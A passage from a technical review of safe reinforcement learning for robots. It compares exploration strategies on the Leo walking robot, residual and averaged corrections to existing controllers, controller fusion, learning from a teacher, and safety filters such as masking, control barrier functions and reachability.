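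Compared with epsilon-greedy, PADA-2 caused a sixteenth of the gear fatigue and 16% fewer falls, and the difference in return was within the margin of error. This is hard to reconcile with Koryakovskiy's conclusion, in the dissertation a year later, that exploration strategies cannot reduce gear fatigue and falls at the same time. No method was best on both, but a designer who currently uses epsilon-greedy could apparently reduce both by switching to PADA-2.

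The OU results fit the explanation less well. Adding PADA's limit to OU reduced falls from 15,919 to 12,435, whereas slower reactions should have increased them. Most of OU's falls seem to come from its constant drift, since ε-OU uses the same drift on a twentieth of the steps and fell only 2,098 times. OU also produced a bolder gait: the foot moved at 0.87 m/s just before it struck the floor, compared with 0.66 m/s for epsilon-greedy. Perhaps the limit prevented more falls by moderating this gait than it caused by slowing reactions.

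In an earlier simulation, Meijdam found no significant difference in falls between PADA and ordinary SARSA, but the study had only 15 runs per method and lifted the limit after about two hours. Neither study examined individual falls to check whether a voltage PADA had ruled out would have prevented them, so slow reactions remain a plausible hypothesis.

### Would the result hold on the real Leo?

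Koryakovskiy and colleagues ran the experiment in simulation because it would have kept breaking the real robot. They studied only one robot in one simulator. They chose the settings for OU and the hybrids to give the highest return, so a designer who tuned OU for safety might see far fewer falls. The fatigue figure leaves out falls and hard footsteps.

Hardware tests do support the idea that forbidding abrupt actions protects the gears. On Meijdam's test bench, random signals broke gearboxes after 3.4 hours on average. Two other gearboxes received a signal that could change by only one level at a time, and both were still intact when Meijdam stopped the tests after 17 hours.

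The same tests cast doubt on the size of the benefit. Meijdam's best prediction for the random signal was 298 seconds, about a fortieth of the time the gearboxes lasted. The simulated 4.4 minutes is close to the real Leo's five minutes, but this may be a coincidence, since falls and footsteps probably did much of the damage to the real robot.

By the study's figures, PADA saves about 77 gears and adds about 1,570 falls, so it is worth using if a fall does less than a twentieth as much damage as the loss of a gear. If the true fatigue is forty times lower, that threshold drops to about an eight-hundredth. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for robots like Leo, whose aluminium gears wear easily, and other methods where falls are the main danger. PADA-2 seems the safest of the three for a designer who does not know which kind of damage matters more.

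### Smoother noise on real robots

Another approach, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), smooths only the exploration noise and leaves the robot's actions unrestricted. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method, and Raffin used it in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2025) to train three machines directly on hardware.

The usual way to explore with continuous actions is to add fresh random noise at every step, which makes a robot shake. In gSDE the noise depends on the robot's state:

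$$a = \mu(s) + \theta_\epsilon\, z(s).$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the action the policy prefers, and $z(s)$ is the output of the last layer of the policy's neural network before the action. The learner draws the random numbers $\theta_\epsilon$ once and keeps them for $n$ steps. During those steps the same state gets the same noise, so the noise changes as smoothly as the robot moves. With $n = 1$ the method is about as jittery as ordinary noise, while a very large $n$ can leave too little variety in a long attempt.

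Raffin measured jerkiness with a *continuity cost*,

$$C = 100 \times \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{\Delta a_{\max}}\right)^{2}\right],$$

which is 0 for a constant action and 100 for one that jumps from one extreme to the other at every step. The table shows results from four simulated locomotion tasks, averaged over ten runs of a million steps. Each cell gives the return, measured with the noise switched off, and then the continuity cost during training.

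| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh at every step | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, redrawn once per episode | 2,741 / 3.1 | 3,044 / 2.6 | 2,503 / 1.8 | 2,267 / 2.2 |
| OU | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |

Raffin describes this as a trade-off between smoothness and performance, but redrawing every eight steps made the actions 15 to 33% smoother by this measure, with a similar or higher return on every task. Redrawing once per episode made them smoother still but lost about a tenth of the return on HalfCheetah and Ant. OU had a lower return than ordinary noise on all four tasks but by far the highest return on Leo, so a ranking of exploration methods from one robot is evidently a poor guide to their ranking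 on another.

The first hardware trials used the neck of David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. Four tendons pull the neck into position. Raffin had to stop the trial with ordinary noise early because it was damaging the tendons, even though each action could change the force on a tendon by no more than 5 N, a limit much like PADA's. With gSDE, a policy learned to reach target poses in two hours, with mean errors of 2.65 mm and 2.85°. A policy that learned for the same time behind a low-pass filter was about as accurate (1.98 mm and 3.53°), but its commands were nearly twice as jittery.

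Raffin also trained a four-legged robot, which had a basic walk after four hours, and a model racing car, which learned basic driving in five to ten minutes. These trials show that smooth noise can make learning on hardware practical. They provide little evidence about the trade-off that Koryakovskiy and colleagues found, because slow reactions were unlikely to cause a damaging fall. The neck and the car do not have to balance, and safety bars kept the four-legged robot from tipping over.

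### Penalties for abrupt actions

Many designers now discourage abrupt actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. Unlike PADA's limit, this penalty removes no policies, but a large one can make doing very little the best choice.

*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a penalty on abrupt actions at weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. The learner succeeded only at the lowest weight, and even then became unstable late in training. At the higher weights, the penalty outweighed the reward for the task. Penalising only changes above a threshold made the policy smoother without making it fail at its task. The learner could then make small corrections without being penalised.

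A moderate penalty can even help. In *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), a simulated robot arm assembling furniture succeeded more often as the penalty for incoherent actions rose, up to a point. Beyond that, its movements kept getting smoother, but it succeeded less often because it could no longer make the necessary corrections. Similarly, PADA-2 had the fewest falls at an intermediate limit.

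*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalizes rapid variation in a policy's actions and keeps them similar in similar states. It reports fewer oscillations with no loss of performance on standard simulated tasks, which suggests that some of the jitter in learned policies serves no purpose. But smoothing may also remove the abrupt actions that a robot needs in an emergency. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) notes that filtering the actions significantly weakens a robot's response to disturbances, and that penalties on the rate of change need tuning by hand.

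Evidence from a different kind of restriction supports the same conclusion. *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) compared humanoid walking controllers under pushes and other disturbances. A controller that had learned to closely follow recorded human movements fell in 21.5% of trials, compared with 4.1% for one trained without the recordings. Recovery sometimes requires a posture that does not occur in the recording, much as Leo may need a voltage that PADA does not allow.

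Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met the problem in *Athena-WBC*, where an 80 kg humanoid learns to copy a large collection of human motions. The robot could not learn some fast motions even when it practised only the ones it had failed. Jiang and colleagues attributed this partly to penalties for effort and abrupt control, which suppressed actions the robot could safely have performed. They trained a specialist policy for these motions without those penalties, and encouraged smoothness through a separate adjustment to the policy that still permits large, orderly changes. They kept the penalties for exceeding limits on joint position, speed and torque, because those limits describe what the hardware can withstand.

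## What is gained and lost by learning on top of an existing controller?

A nominal controller can already do the task, if not very well, so it provides information about how to walk that a ban on abrupt voltages does not. A learner can add a correction to the controller's action, average its own action with the controller's, take over gradually, or start from a copy of the controller. These methods differ in how far the final policy can depart from the controller and in what prevents failures during training.

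### Adding a correction

In *residual learning*, the nominal controller $\pi_0$ keeps running and the learner adds a correction $\delta$ to each of its actions:

$$a = \pi_0(s) + \delta(s), \qquad |\delta(s)| \le b.$$

The bound $b$ is optional. If the correction starts near zero, the machine initially behaves as it did before learning. *Residual MPC* (2025) gives a reason this can speed up learning: when the desired output is close to one already available, a network often learns the difference between them faster and more accurately than the whole output.

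In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks with difficulties such as sensor noise, wrong models and badly calibrated controllers. The corrections substantially improved on every type of initial controller and made it possible to solve long tasks with rare rewards, on which reinforcement learning alone failed. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), Johannink and colleagues applied the method to a real robot, correcting a conventional controller for an assembly task.

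A simple example shows what the bound does. Suppose a nominal controller steers a cart towards a mark on a table and halves the remaining distance at every step. The learner may shift the cart by up to 5 cm per step. If it always pushes the same way, the controller keeps halving the effect of earlier pushes, so a cart that starts at the mark strays by at most

$$5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots = 10 \text{ cm}.$$

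A table edge 12 cm from the mark is therefore no danger. But if the best place for the cart is 15 cm from the mark on the other side, the learner can never hold it there. A bound of 10 cm per step would let the cart reach anywhere within 20 cm of the mark, including both that place and the edge.

More generally, a controller that removes a fraction $k$ of the distance at each step lets the learner move the cart up to $b/k$ from the mark. This distance limits both how much the learner can disturb the cart and what it can achieve. With a larger $k$, the learner can make larger corrections without moving the cart further from the mark, but the controller also counteracts useful corrections more strongly.

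The bound on the corrections protects the machine only if the nominal controller can compensate for them. Padalkar (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, simulated a robot that had learned from demonstrations how to pass through a narrow gap. A residual learner then explored equally in all directions around this motion, and the robot often hit the walls and entered a forbidden zone. Hand-written safety filters prevented both, but the robot still often got stuck at the gap.

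### Corrections to large pretrained policies

The nominal controller is now often a large neural network trained on demonstrations. One common kind is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Researchers can freeze such a network and train a much smaller one to correct its actions.

*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a system. The base is π0, a general-purpose robot policy, fine-tuned on 2,560 demonstrations of each part of the task. A second network, which sees only the view from the robot's wrist, supplies a correction that the system multiplies by 0.1. This network's last layer starts at zero, so at first the robot follows the base policy almost exactly.

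In *SENTINEL* (2025), where a humanoid robot follows verbal instructions, the factor is only 0.02, and the reward also penalizes large corrections. The robots and their actions differ, so these factors do not show that one learner has five times as much freedom as the other. A factor sets a firm bound on the corrections only if the second network's output is itself bounded.

Even when the correction to each action is limited, many small corrections can together change a robot's behaviour completely. The *SENTINEL* reward normally includes a bonus when the base policy signals that the task is finished. Without this bonus, the humanoid tended to stand still, which avoided the large penalty for falling. It had a high success rate by the measure used in training, but it followed instructions very poorly.

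Other systems differ mainly in where the corrections come from and what happens to them afterwards:

- Policy Decorator, which *Res-HIL* describes, bounds the corrections and increases exploration gradually.
- *Res-HIL* itself uses human interventions to show the learner which corrections help in states where the base policy fails. This reduces its reliance on trial and error.
- *VLaRL* (2026) trains the correction entirely in simulation, so the real robot does no exploring.
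- ResiP, in the account given in *VLaRL*, also learns its corrections in simulation, and then trains a camera-based policy to reproduce the improved behaviour.

ResiP suggests a way around a tight bound on the corrections. Once a new policy has learned the corrected behavior, a designer could in principle train another set of corrections on top of it, and so move further from the original controller in each round.

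We cannot tell from one chosen factor how well the robot would do with a tighter or looser one. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) measured a closely related effect in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* by varying how much weight the learner had.

### Averaging the learner and the controller

Cheng and colleagues average the learner's action $u_\theta$ with the nominal controller's action $u_0$:

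$$u = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_\theta + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_0.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the nominal controller. The average is also the action that minimises $(u-u_\theta)^2 + \lambda(u-u_0)^2$, so the rule in effect penalises departures from the nominal controller.

With $\lambda = 3$, the learner has a quarter of the weight and the controller three quarters. Suppose the controller proposes 4 V and the learner −4 V. The motor then receives

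$$\tfrac14 \times (-4) + \tfrac34 \times 4 = 2 \text{ V}.$$

The benefit is reliability. Reinforcement learning often gives very different results from one run to the next because initial values and experience differ by chance. If the learner's proposal varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 V, the average has a standard deviation of only 1 V, so the variance due to learning falls by a factor of $(1+\lambda)^2$, here 16.

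The drawback is a bias towards the nominal controller. If −4 V was the best action in the example, the motor voltage is still 6 V away from it, three quarters of the original 8 V gap.

| $\lambda$ | Learner's weight | Variance due to learning | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 5/6 |

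Cheng and colleagues state the bias as a bound on policies. Let $D(\pi,\pi')$ measure how differently two policies choose their actions, and let $D_{\text{sub}}$ be the distance between the nominal controller and the best policy. Then the mixed policy $\pi_k$ satisfies

$$D_{\text{sub}} - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}D(\pi_\theta,\pi_0) \;\le\; D(\pi_k,\pi_{\text{opt}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}D_{\text{sub}},$$

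where the upper bound applies once learning has converged. The published proof measures $D$ by differences in probability and blends the probabilities of the two policies, although the algorithm averages their actions. For averaged actions, the formula works if $D$ is simply the difference between the actions, as in the voltage example.

The upper bound assumes that the learner settles on the policy it would have found alone. A learner that trains with the averaging in place can compensate for it. To obtain −4 V in the example, it would have to propose −28 V, since a quarter of −28 plus 3 is −4. On a motor with a limit of 10 V it can propose at most −10 V, which gives an average of 0.5 V. With this limit on the learner's output, averaging becomes a hard restriction on the combined action. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their bounds apply to the policy, not the reward. The size of a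 difference in actions may not reflect how much it reduces the return.

The rule can also give a guarantee of stability. If the nominal controller is designed to withstand disturbances, the learner's influence can count as one of them. Cheng and colleagues proved that the machine then settles within a distance

$$R = A\,C_D + \frac{B\,C_\pi}{1+\lambda}$$

of its target state. Here $C_D$ bounds the error of the model, $C_\pi$ bounds the difference between the learner's action and the controller's, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the machine and the controller. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 3 cuts the second term to a quarter but does nothing about the first. The proof applies only where the nominal controller can stabilise the machine, and every state within the distance $R$ must be harmless for the machine to be safe.

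Cheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with a nominal controller based on a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%. The second used recordings of cars following each other along 8 miles of public road. The learner controlled the fourth car, and its reward penalised fuel consumption and near-collisions. The third was a simulated car race.

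The best fixed values of $\lambda$ were about 4 for the pole and 5 for the cars, so the learner did best with only about a fifth or a sixth of the weight. Lower values gave worse and less consistent results, because the learner had too little data to search a larger set of policies. Higher values gave more consistent results, but these were also worse because the policy was too cautious.

On the pole task, Cheng and colleagues also first trained the learner to imitate the nominal controller, then let it learn freely. This soft bias gave lower returns and less consistent results than permanent averaging. A hard restriction can therefore be the better choice when data are scarce.

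A designer can also let $\lambda$ vary. Cheng and colleagues' adaptive version raises it after the learner predicts its return badly and lowers it after a good prediction. In the car race, this gave the fastest laps. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) learns a separate weight for each state. It includes a proof that if there is a single best policy and the learner converges to it, the controller's weight and the bias both fall to zero. Convergence is a strong assumption because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, learners with deep neural networks often fail to converge.

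Changing the weight makes learning harder, because the same action the learner proposes then has different effects at different times. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) therefore gives the learner the current weight as an additional input.

### Two ways to correct a planner on Leo

Koryakovskiy combined residual learning with a model-based controller to make Leo squat. The nominal controller used *model predictive control*. It planned one second ahead with a model of the robot, carried out the first action and then planned again. The plan had to move the hips between heights of 28 and 35 cm while keeping the robot's centre of mass above its feet. Koryakovskiy fixed the feet to a plate and counted a fall whenever the torso tilted by more than 57.3°.

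The planner's model had no friction. The planner completed three squats in 15 seconds on a simulated robot that was also frictionless. When Koryakovskiy added realistic friction to the simulated robot but not to the model, the planner completed no squats because the robot stopped short of both target heights.

Koryakovskiy tried two ways of learning a correction to the planner's voltages. They differ only in the reward:

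- *Compensatory Action Learning* (CAL) rewards the learner for doing the task well, by nearly the same measure that the planner uses.
- *Model-Plant Mismatch Learning* (MPML) rewards the learner for making the robot behave like its model. After each step it compares the real state $x_{k+1}$ with the predicted state $\hat x_{k+1}$, and the reward is higher the smaller the difference.

Suppose the model predicts that a certain voltage will bend the knee by 3° in the next step, but friction limits the movement to 1°. MPML then rewards extra voltage until the knee moves by 3°, whereas CAL rewards it only if the squat improves.

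The table shows simulated results, averaged over ten runs, after a million steps (about nine hours) of practice. The costs, multiplied by ten here, measure how well the robot reached the upper and lower heights. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets CAL's time horizon.

| Robot and controller | Squats in 15 s | Cost, upper height | Cost, lower height |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction, planner alone | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
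| Friction, planner alone | 0 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Friction, CAL, $\gamma = 0.97$ | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Friction, CAL, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 3.9 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Friction, MPML | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Both methods removed most of the loss due to friction. The same learning algorithm without the planner needed about a hundred times as many steps.

The planner also protected the robot. Koryakovskiy varied the exploration noise up to a level of 0.25, and the robot never fell with either method. It exceeded the planner's posture limits only at noise levels above 0.1, ten times the level later used on the real Leo. Without the planner, the robot fell least at a level of 0.02, and more noise made falls more likely. The planner helped because it reacted immediately to any deviation that exploration caused, though Koryakovskiy notes that this does not guarantee safety.

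On the real Leo, where friction varies with motor temperature and torque, the planner alone again managed no squats. Koryakovskiy then ran MPML three times from the start, with the temperature of the knee motors as an extra input to the learner. All three runs reached stable squatting within 7.25 hours, without a fall or a damaged motor. By the end, the robot averaged 3.3 squats in 15 seconds. Two of the runs took longer because the motors heated above 40 °C and the learner had to explore again under the new conditions.

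These runs are hard to compare with the early Leo's five minutes of learning to walk, because squatting with fixed feet involves no footsteps and little risk of toppling. The voltages in the MPML runs also oscillated strongly, which could wear out gears over a longer period. Koryakovskiy attributes this partly to a cycle in which friction drops once a joint starts to move, the joint overshoots, and the planner pushes it back. For harder tasks, Koryakovskiy recommends bounding the corrections so that the planner can always compensate for them.

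Koryakovskiy could not extend the method to walking because no planner known at the time could handle, in real time, the abrupt change when a foot lands. More recently, *Residual MPC* applied learned corrections to a predictive controller for locomotion.

### Why MPML cannot surpass its model's plan

Koryakovskiy proved that the robot's behaviour approaches the best behaviour of the model if, and only if, the mismatch between them disappears. Leo's cost $L$ depends only on the robot's state, so when the real and predicted states agree at every step,

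$$\sum_k L(x_k) = \sum_k L(\hat x_k).$$

The robot then does exactly as well as the model's plan. It could do better only by moving in ways the model does not predict, and MPML penalises any such movement. For example, if the real knee had some springiness that helped the robot rise, the learner would use voltage to counteract it.

MPML replaces the original reward with one under which the model's plan scores best. Better movements remain possible, but more practice only brings the robot closer to that plan. A small mismatch that remains after learning may make the result slightly better or worse.

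CAL does not have this limit. On the frictionless robot with $\gamma = 0.99$, it reduced the cost of reaching the upper height from 5.2 with the planner to 5.1 and raised the number of squats from 3.0 to 3.5. The experiment switches to the next target as soon as the robot comes within 1 cm of the current one. CAL can learn to exploit this rule, which the planner has no information about.

Koryakovskiy still chose MPML for the real robot because it learned almost twice as fast and its results were easier to predict. A designer can inspect the model's plan in advance and know roughly what the robot will do. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the plan is nearly as good as the best policy, as it was for squatting. If the model is poor, the plan may not suit the real robot, and the motors may be too weak to make the robot follow it. In a separate comparison without these corrections, Koryakovskiy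 found that planning with a sufficiently inaccurate model performs worse than learning alone.

### Handing over control as uncertainty falls

A fixed bound or weight restricts an experienced learner as much as a beginner. Controller fusion instead gives the learner more influence as it becomes more certain. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, treat each proposed action as a bell curve, whose width expresses uncertainty, and multiply the two curves. When a trained system is in use, the mean of the combined curve is

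$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\mu_\theta + \sigma_\theta^2\,\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_\theta^2},$$

where $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the learner's curve, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ those of the nominal controller's. To estimate $\sigma_\theta$, Rana and colleagues train five policies separately and measure how much they disagree.

Suppose the learner outputs a speed of 0.8 and the controller outputs 0.2, with $\sigma_0 = 0.3$. The robot moves at 0.74 if the five policies output similar speeds and $\sigma_\theta$ is 0.1, but at 0.26 if their speeds vary widely and $\sigma_\theta$ is 0.9.

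During training, Rana and colleagues used a schedule that gradually shifted control from the nominal controller to the learner. Without the schedule, the learner soon settled on a policy about as good as the nominal controller and stopped improving. Here again, the controller's permanent influence restricted the learner, and gradually removing that influence let the controller guide early exploration without limiting later improvement.

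The method was tested on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. All training took place in simulation. The simulation score in the table combines success with how direct the path was, and its maximum is 1. The last two columns give the time the real robot took on two routes through an office.

| Controller | Familiar simulated arenas | New simulated arena | Office route 1 | Office route 2 |
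|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.793 | 0.666 | 271 s | 148 s |
| Learned, on its own | 0.946 | 0.608 | Collision | Collision |
| Fusion | 0.965 | 0.728 | 184 s | 131 s |

The learned policy was much better than the nominal controller in familiar arenas but worse in a new one, and it failed on both office routes. Fusion did better than both in every test. A carefully tuned conventional planner took 154 and 153 seconds on the office routes, which was faster than fusion on one and slower on the other. Improving a mediocre controller may therefore give some of the same benefit as learning on top of it.

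Once the timetable runs out during training, the nominal controller no longer protects the robot. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the disagreement between the learner's policies during training as well. The learner takes over in states where its policies agree, and the nominal controller keeps most of the control elsewhere.

The designer still has to choose a minimum for $\sigma_0$, because a controller with no uncertainty would never give up control. This minimum also affects which policies the learner can find. Early in training, the robot explores mainly within the width of the nominal controller's curve. If the best route lies outside the explored region, the learner will miss it. A larger minimum widens the region but also gives an uncertain learner more influence.

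Fusion has two further weaknesses. Policies that agree may all be wrong, particularly if they were trained in the same flawed simulator. And if the learner and controller are both confident but propose opposite actions, the average may suit neither. For example, if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average could send the robot straight into it. Rana and colleagues suggest handing full control to the nominal controller when the two disagree completely.

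### Learning from a teacher

A learner can also copy an existing controller, which García and Fernández call the teacher, and then try to improve the copy. They warn that the teacher's ability heavily limits a policy derived from its demonstrations. The copy may even be worse than the teacher, as in their simulated business task, where the teacher earned an average of 5.24 million euros per attempt and the copy earned 4.02 million.

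Even making a safe copy of the existing controller, or teacher, can be hard. García and Fernández recorded 600,000 of the teacher's states and actions in a helicopter hovering task. A policy that used the action from the most similar recorded state crashed continually, because small errors took the helicopter into states that the recordings did not cover. To produce a final copy that flew without crashing, they let the teacher take over whenever no recorded state was close enough and added its responses to the recordings.

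The learner tries to surpass the teacher by adding random noise to the actions it copied. It keeps a change only if the attempt went nearly as well as the best so far and the new action led to a better result than expected. The teacher takes over again in unfamiliar states. This makes accidents less likely, but there is no proof that the teacher can always recover.

The amount of noise determines both how much the learner improves and how often it crashes. In a simulated parking task, the teacher drove the long way round an obstacle. With no noise, the car never crashed but did no better than the copy. With a small amount of noise, it improved slightly and still never crashed. With a hundred times as much noise, the learner found the shorter route on the other side but had about 79 collisions in 500 attempts. Another tenfold increase in noise caused more collisions and lowered the return.

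For a car that could not survive 79 collisions, even this soft bias towards the copied route would have acted as a hard restriction.

The helicopter task shows that a learner can sometimes far outperform its teacher without accidents. The teacher's average return per attempt was about −78,000 (closer to zero is better). With a medium amount of noise, the learner averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 attempts and never crashed. Ten times more noise raised the average to about −15,000 but caused some crashes.

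These results also depend on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbances to the steering in the parking task, the copied policy crashed repeatedly even without exploring. A teacher that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another, and a policy copied from it is safe only where its actions still have the same effects.

Padalkar lets the learner explore more where the demonstrations differ and less where they agree. At the narrow gap where residual learning caused collisions, the demonstrations were nearly identical, so the robot explored little there. It got through from the first attempt and avoided the walls, and it still learned to get around an obstacle elsewhere.

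Padalkar used the method to teach a real robot arm to join two halves of an electrical connector. Copying the demonstrations did not work, because they contained too little information about the forces between the parts. With learning, the robot mastered the task in 45 attempts on average and reduced the force it used. The method relies on people being consistent where precision matters. If they all do part of the task the same way out of habit, the learner will explore just as little in that part and may miss a better way of doing the task.

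## Must a safety filter lower the performance a learner can reach?

A nominal controller can make accidents rarer, but it usually cannot detect whether a particular action is dangerous. A safety filter checks every action the learner selects and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. In an October 2025 proof, Oh and colleagues showed that a filter that blocks only unsafe actions does not lower the performance a learner can reach, although many researchers have assumed that filtering does. An older approach needs no such checks because it gives the learner only acceptable actions to choose from.

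### Actions that are safe by design

The action set that Singh and colleagues built for motion planning still allowed some unacceptable policies. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the actions in a way that guarantees the machine reaches its goal. They used a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state $s$ a number $L(s)$ that is positive everywhere outside the goal. If every available action either reaches the goal or lowers this number by at least $\Delta$, the machine reaches the goal from $s$ within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up. With $L(s) = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is at most 20 steps, even if the learner picks its actions at random.

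One of their tests was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. Its motor supplies at most 22.5% of the torque it would take to hold the pendulum out horizontally, so it has to build up energy by swinging back and forth. With $\theta$ as the angle from upright, the energy is

$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac12\dot\theta^2.$$

A pendulum hanging at rest has energy $E = 0$. At $E = 2$ it has just enough energy to rise to the top with the motor off, so Perkins and Barto used $L = 2 - E$. A torque $u$ changes the energy at the rate $\dot\theta u$, so pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy. They designed two controllers that do this, one mostly at full torque and one at half, and let the learner choose between them once a second.

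They compared this learner with three that had more freedom, over 25 runs each. Trials ended after 900 seconds at the latest.

| Actions available | Average time, first 10 learning trials (s) | Longest learning trial (s) | Average time, last 1,000 test trials (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 25.4 | 34.6 | 21.0 |
| The same, plus full torque in either direction | 35.8 | 80.9 | 19.8 |
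| Full torque in either direction | 62.1 | 171 | 19.5 |
| Full torque in either direction, plus a balancing controller | 317 | 900 (limit) | 18.7 |

Only the first learner reached the goal in every learning and test trial. The second learner had the same two controllers but was free not to use them, and it ran out of time in some test trials.

In return, the first learner's final policy took 12% longer than the last learner's. The faster policies push against the motion as the pendulum slows down, which turns it round sooner. The motor adds energy slowly when the pendulum is nearly still, so spending less time near standstill adds more energy overall. But pushing against the motion briefly lowers the energy, and neither of the two safe controllers does that.

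Most of the lost time came from making the pendulum reach its goal reliably. The first three learners switched the motor off once the energy reached 2, which kept the pendulum from swinging dangerously fast. The third did so without the energy-raising controllers and was 1.5 seconds faster than the first. The switch-off rule seems to have added at most a further 0.8 seconds, though the fourth learner's balancing controller makes that comparison less certain.

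### How a filter checks an action

A filter starts from the full set of actions and rules some of them out in each state. It usually works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter works out which states could follow, with an allowance for disturbances and errors in the model.
3. It checks that all these states are safe and that each leaves at least one safe action for the next step.
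4. If they pass, the machine carries out the proposed action. If not, it carries out a substitute.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such methods, points out that a valid filter may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Like the uncertain model of Yang and colleagues, the filter's model must cover everything relevant the real machine might do, and a cruder model makes the filter reject more actions.

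*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the mask raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. PADA restricts Leo's voltages in a similar way, although its limits depend on the last voltage rather than on predicted danger. According to *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), earlier research found that training is more efficient with masking than with penalties for unwanted actions.

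Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues map the full range of actions onto a safe range, but their method works only if both ranges have the same centre. If a motor accepts −10 to 10 V and only voltages above 4 V are unsafe, the mask allows −4 to 4 V and excludes the safe voltages below −4 V.

*Projection* lets the policy choose freely and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. It often relies on a *control barrier function* $h(s)$, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. Every action must satisfy

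$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

so the machine can approach the edge only at a rate proportional to the margin it has left. For a vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s², a suitable $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, $d - v^2/16$. At 12 m/s and 16 m from the wall, the vehicle has $16 - 9 = 7$ m to spare. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter makes it brake at

$$8\left(1 - \frac{7}{12}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

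or more, although it could safely coast for another half a second. With $\alpha = 2$ it could still accelerate a little. A designer can therefore know the safe set exactly and still make the filter too cautious near its edge.

At each step, a *predictive filter* searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action and which ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as standstill. It therefore does not need a formula for the whole safe set. If the search fails, the machine continues with the last sequence that worked. Because the filter looks only a fixed time ahead, it can also be too cautious. For example, if it looked one second ahead and the vehicle had to be able to stop within that time, the vehicle could not exceed 8 m/s even a kilometre from the wall.

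A *reachability-based filter* uses the largest safe set, which the designer computes in advance. Let $g(s)$ be the margin to failure in state $s$, negative once the machine has failed. The designer then solves

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ and $a$ (the worst possible one, if there are disturbances). $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from $s$ onwards. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the maximal safe set, and the filter blocks an action only if it leads out of that set.

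This method comes closest to blocking only unsafe actions, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables and Oh and colleagues at six, while Leo's state has ten. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for machines with more variables, but without a guarantee.

### Moving along the constraint

A designer can also change the coordinates in which the learner acts, so that no action breaks a constraint. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) explains one such method, ATACOM. Suppose a joint's position $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. ATACOM adds a *slack variable* $\mu$, here with the rule

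$$x^2 + \mu^2 = 1,$$

so that the pair $(x, \mu)$ always lies on a circle. The learner chooses only the speed $a$ at which the pair moves round the circle, and the joint moves at $\dot x = a\mu$. As $x$ approaches 1, $\mu$ approaches 0 and the joint slows to a stop, however large $a$ is. For a robot with many joints and constraints the circle becomes a curved surface, or *manifold*, and the learner chooses a direction along it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extended the method to mobile robots and to obstacles with complicated shapes.

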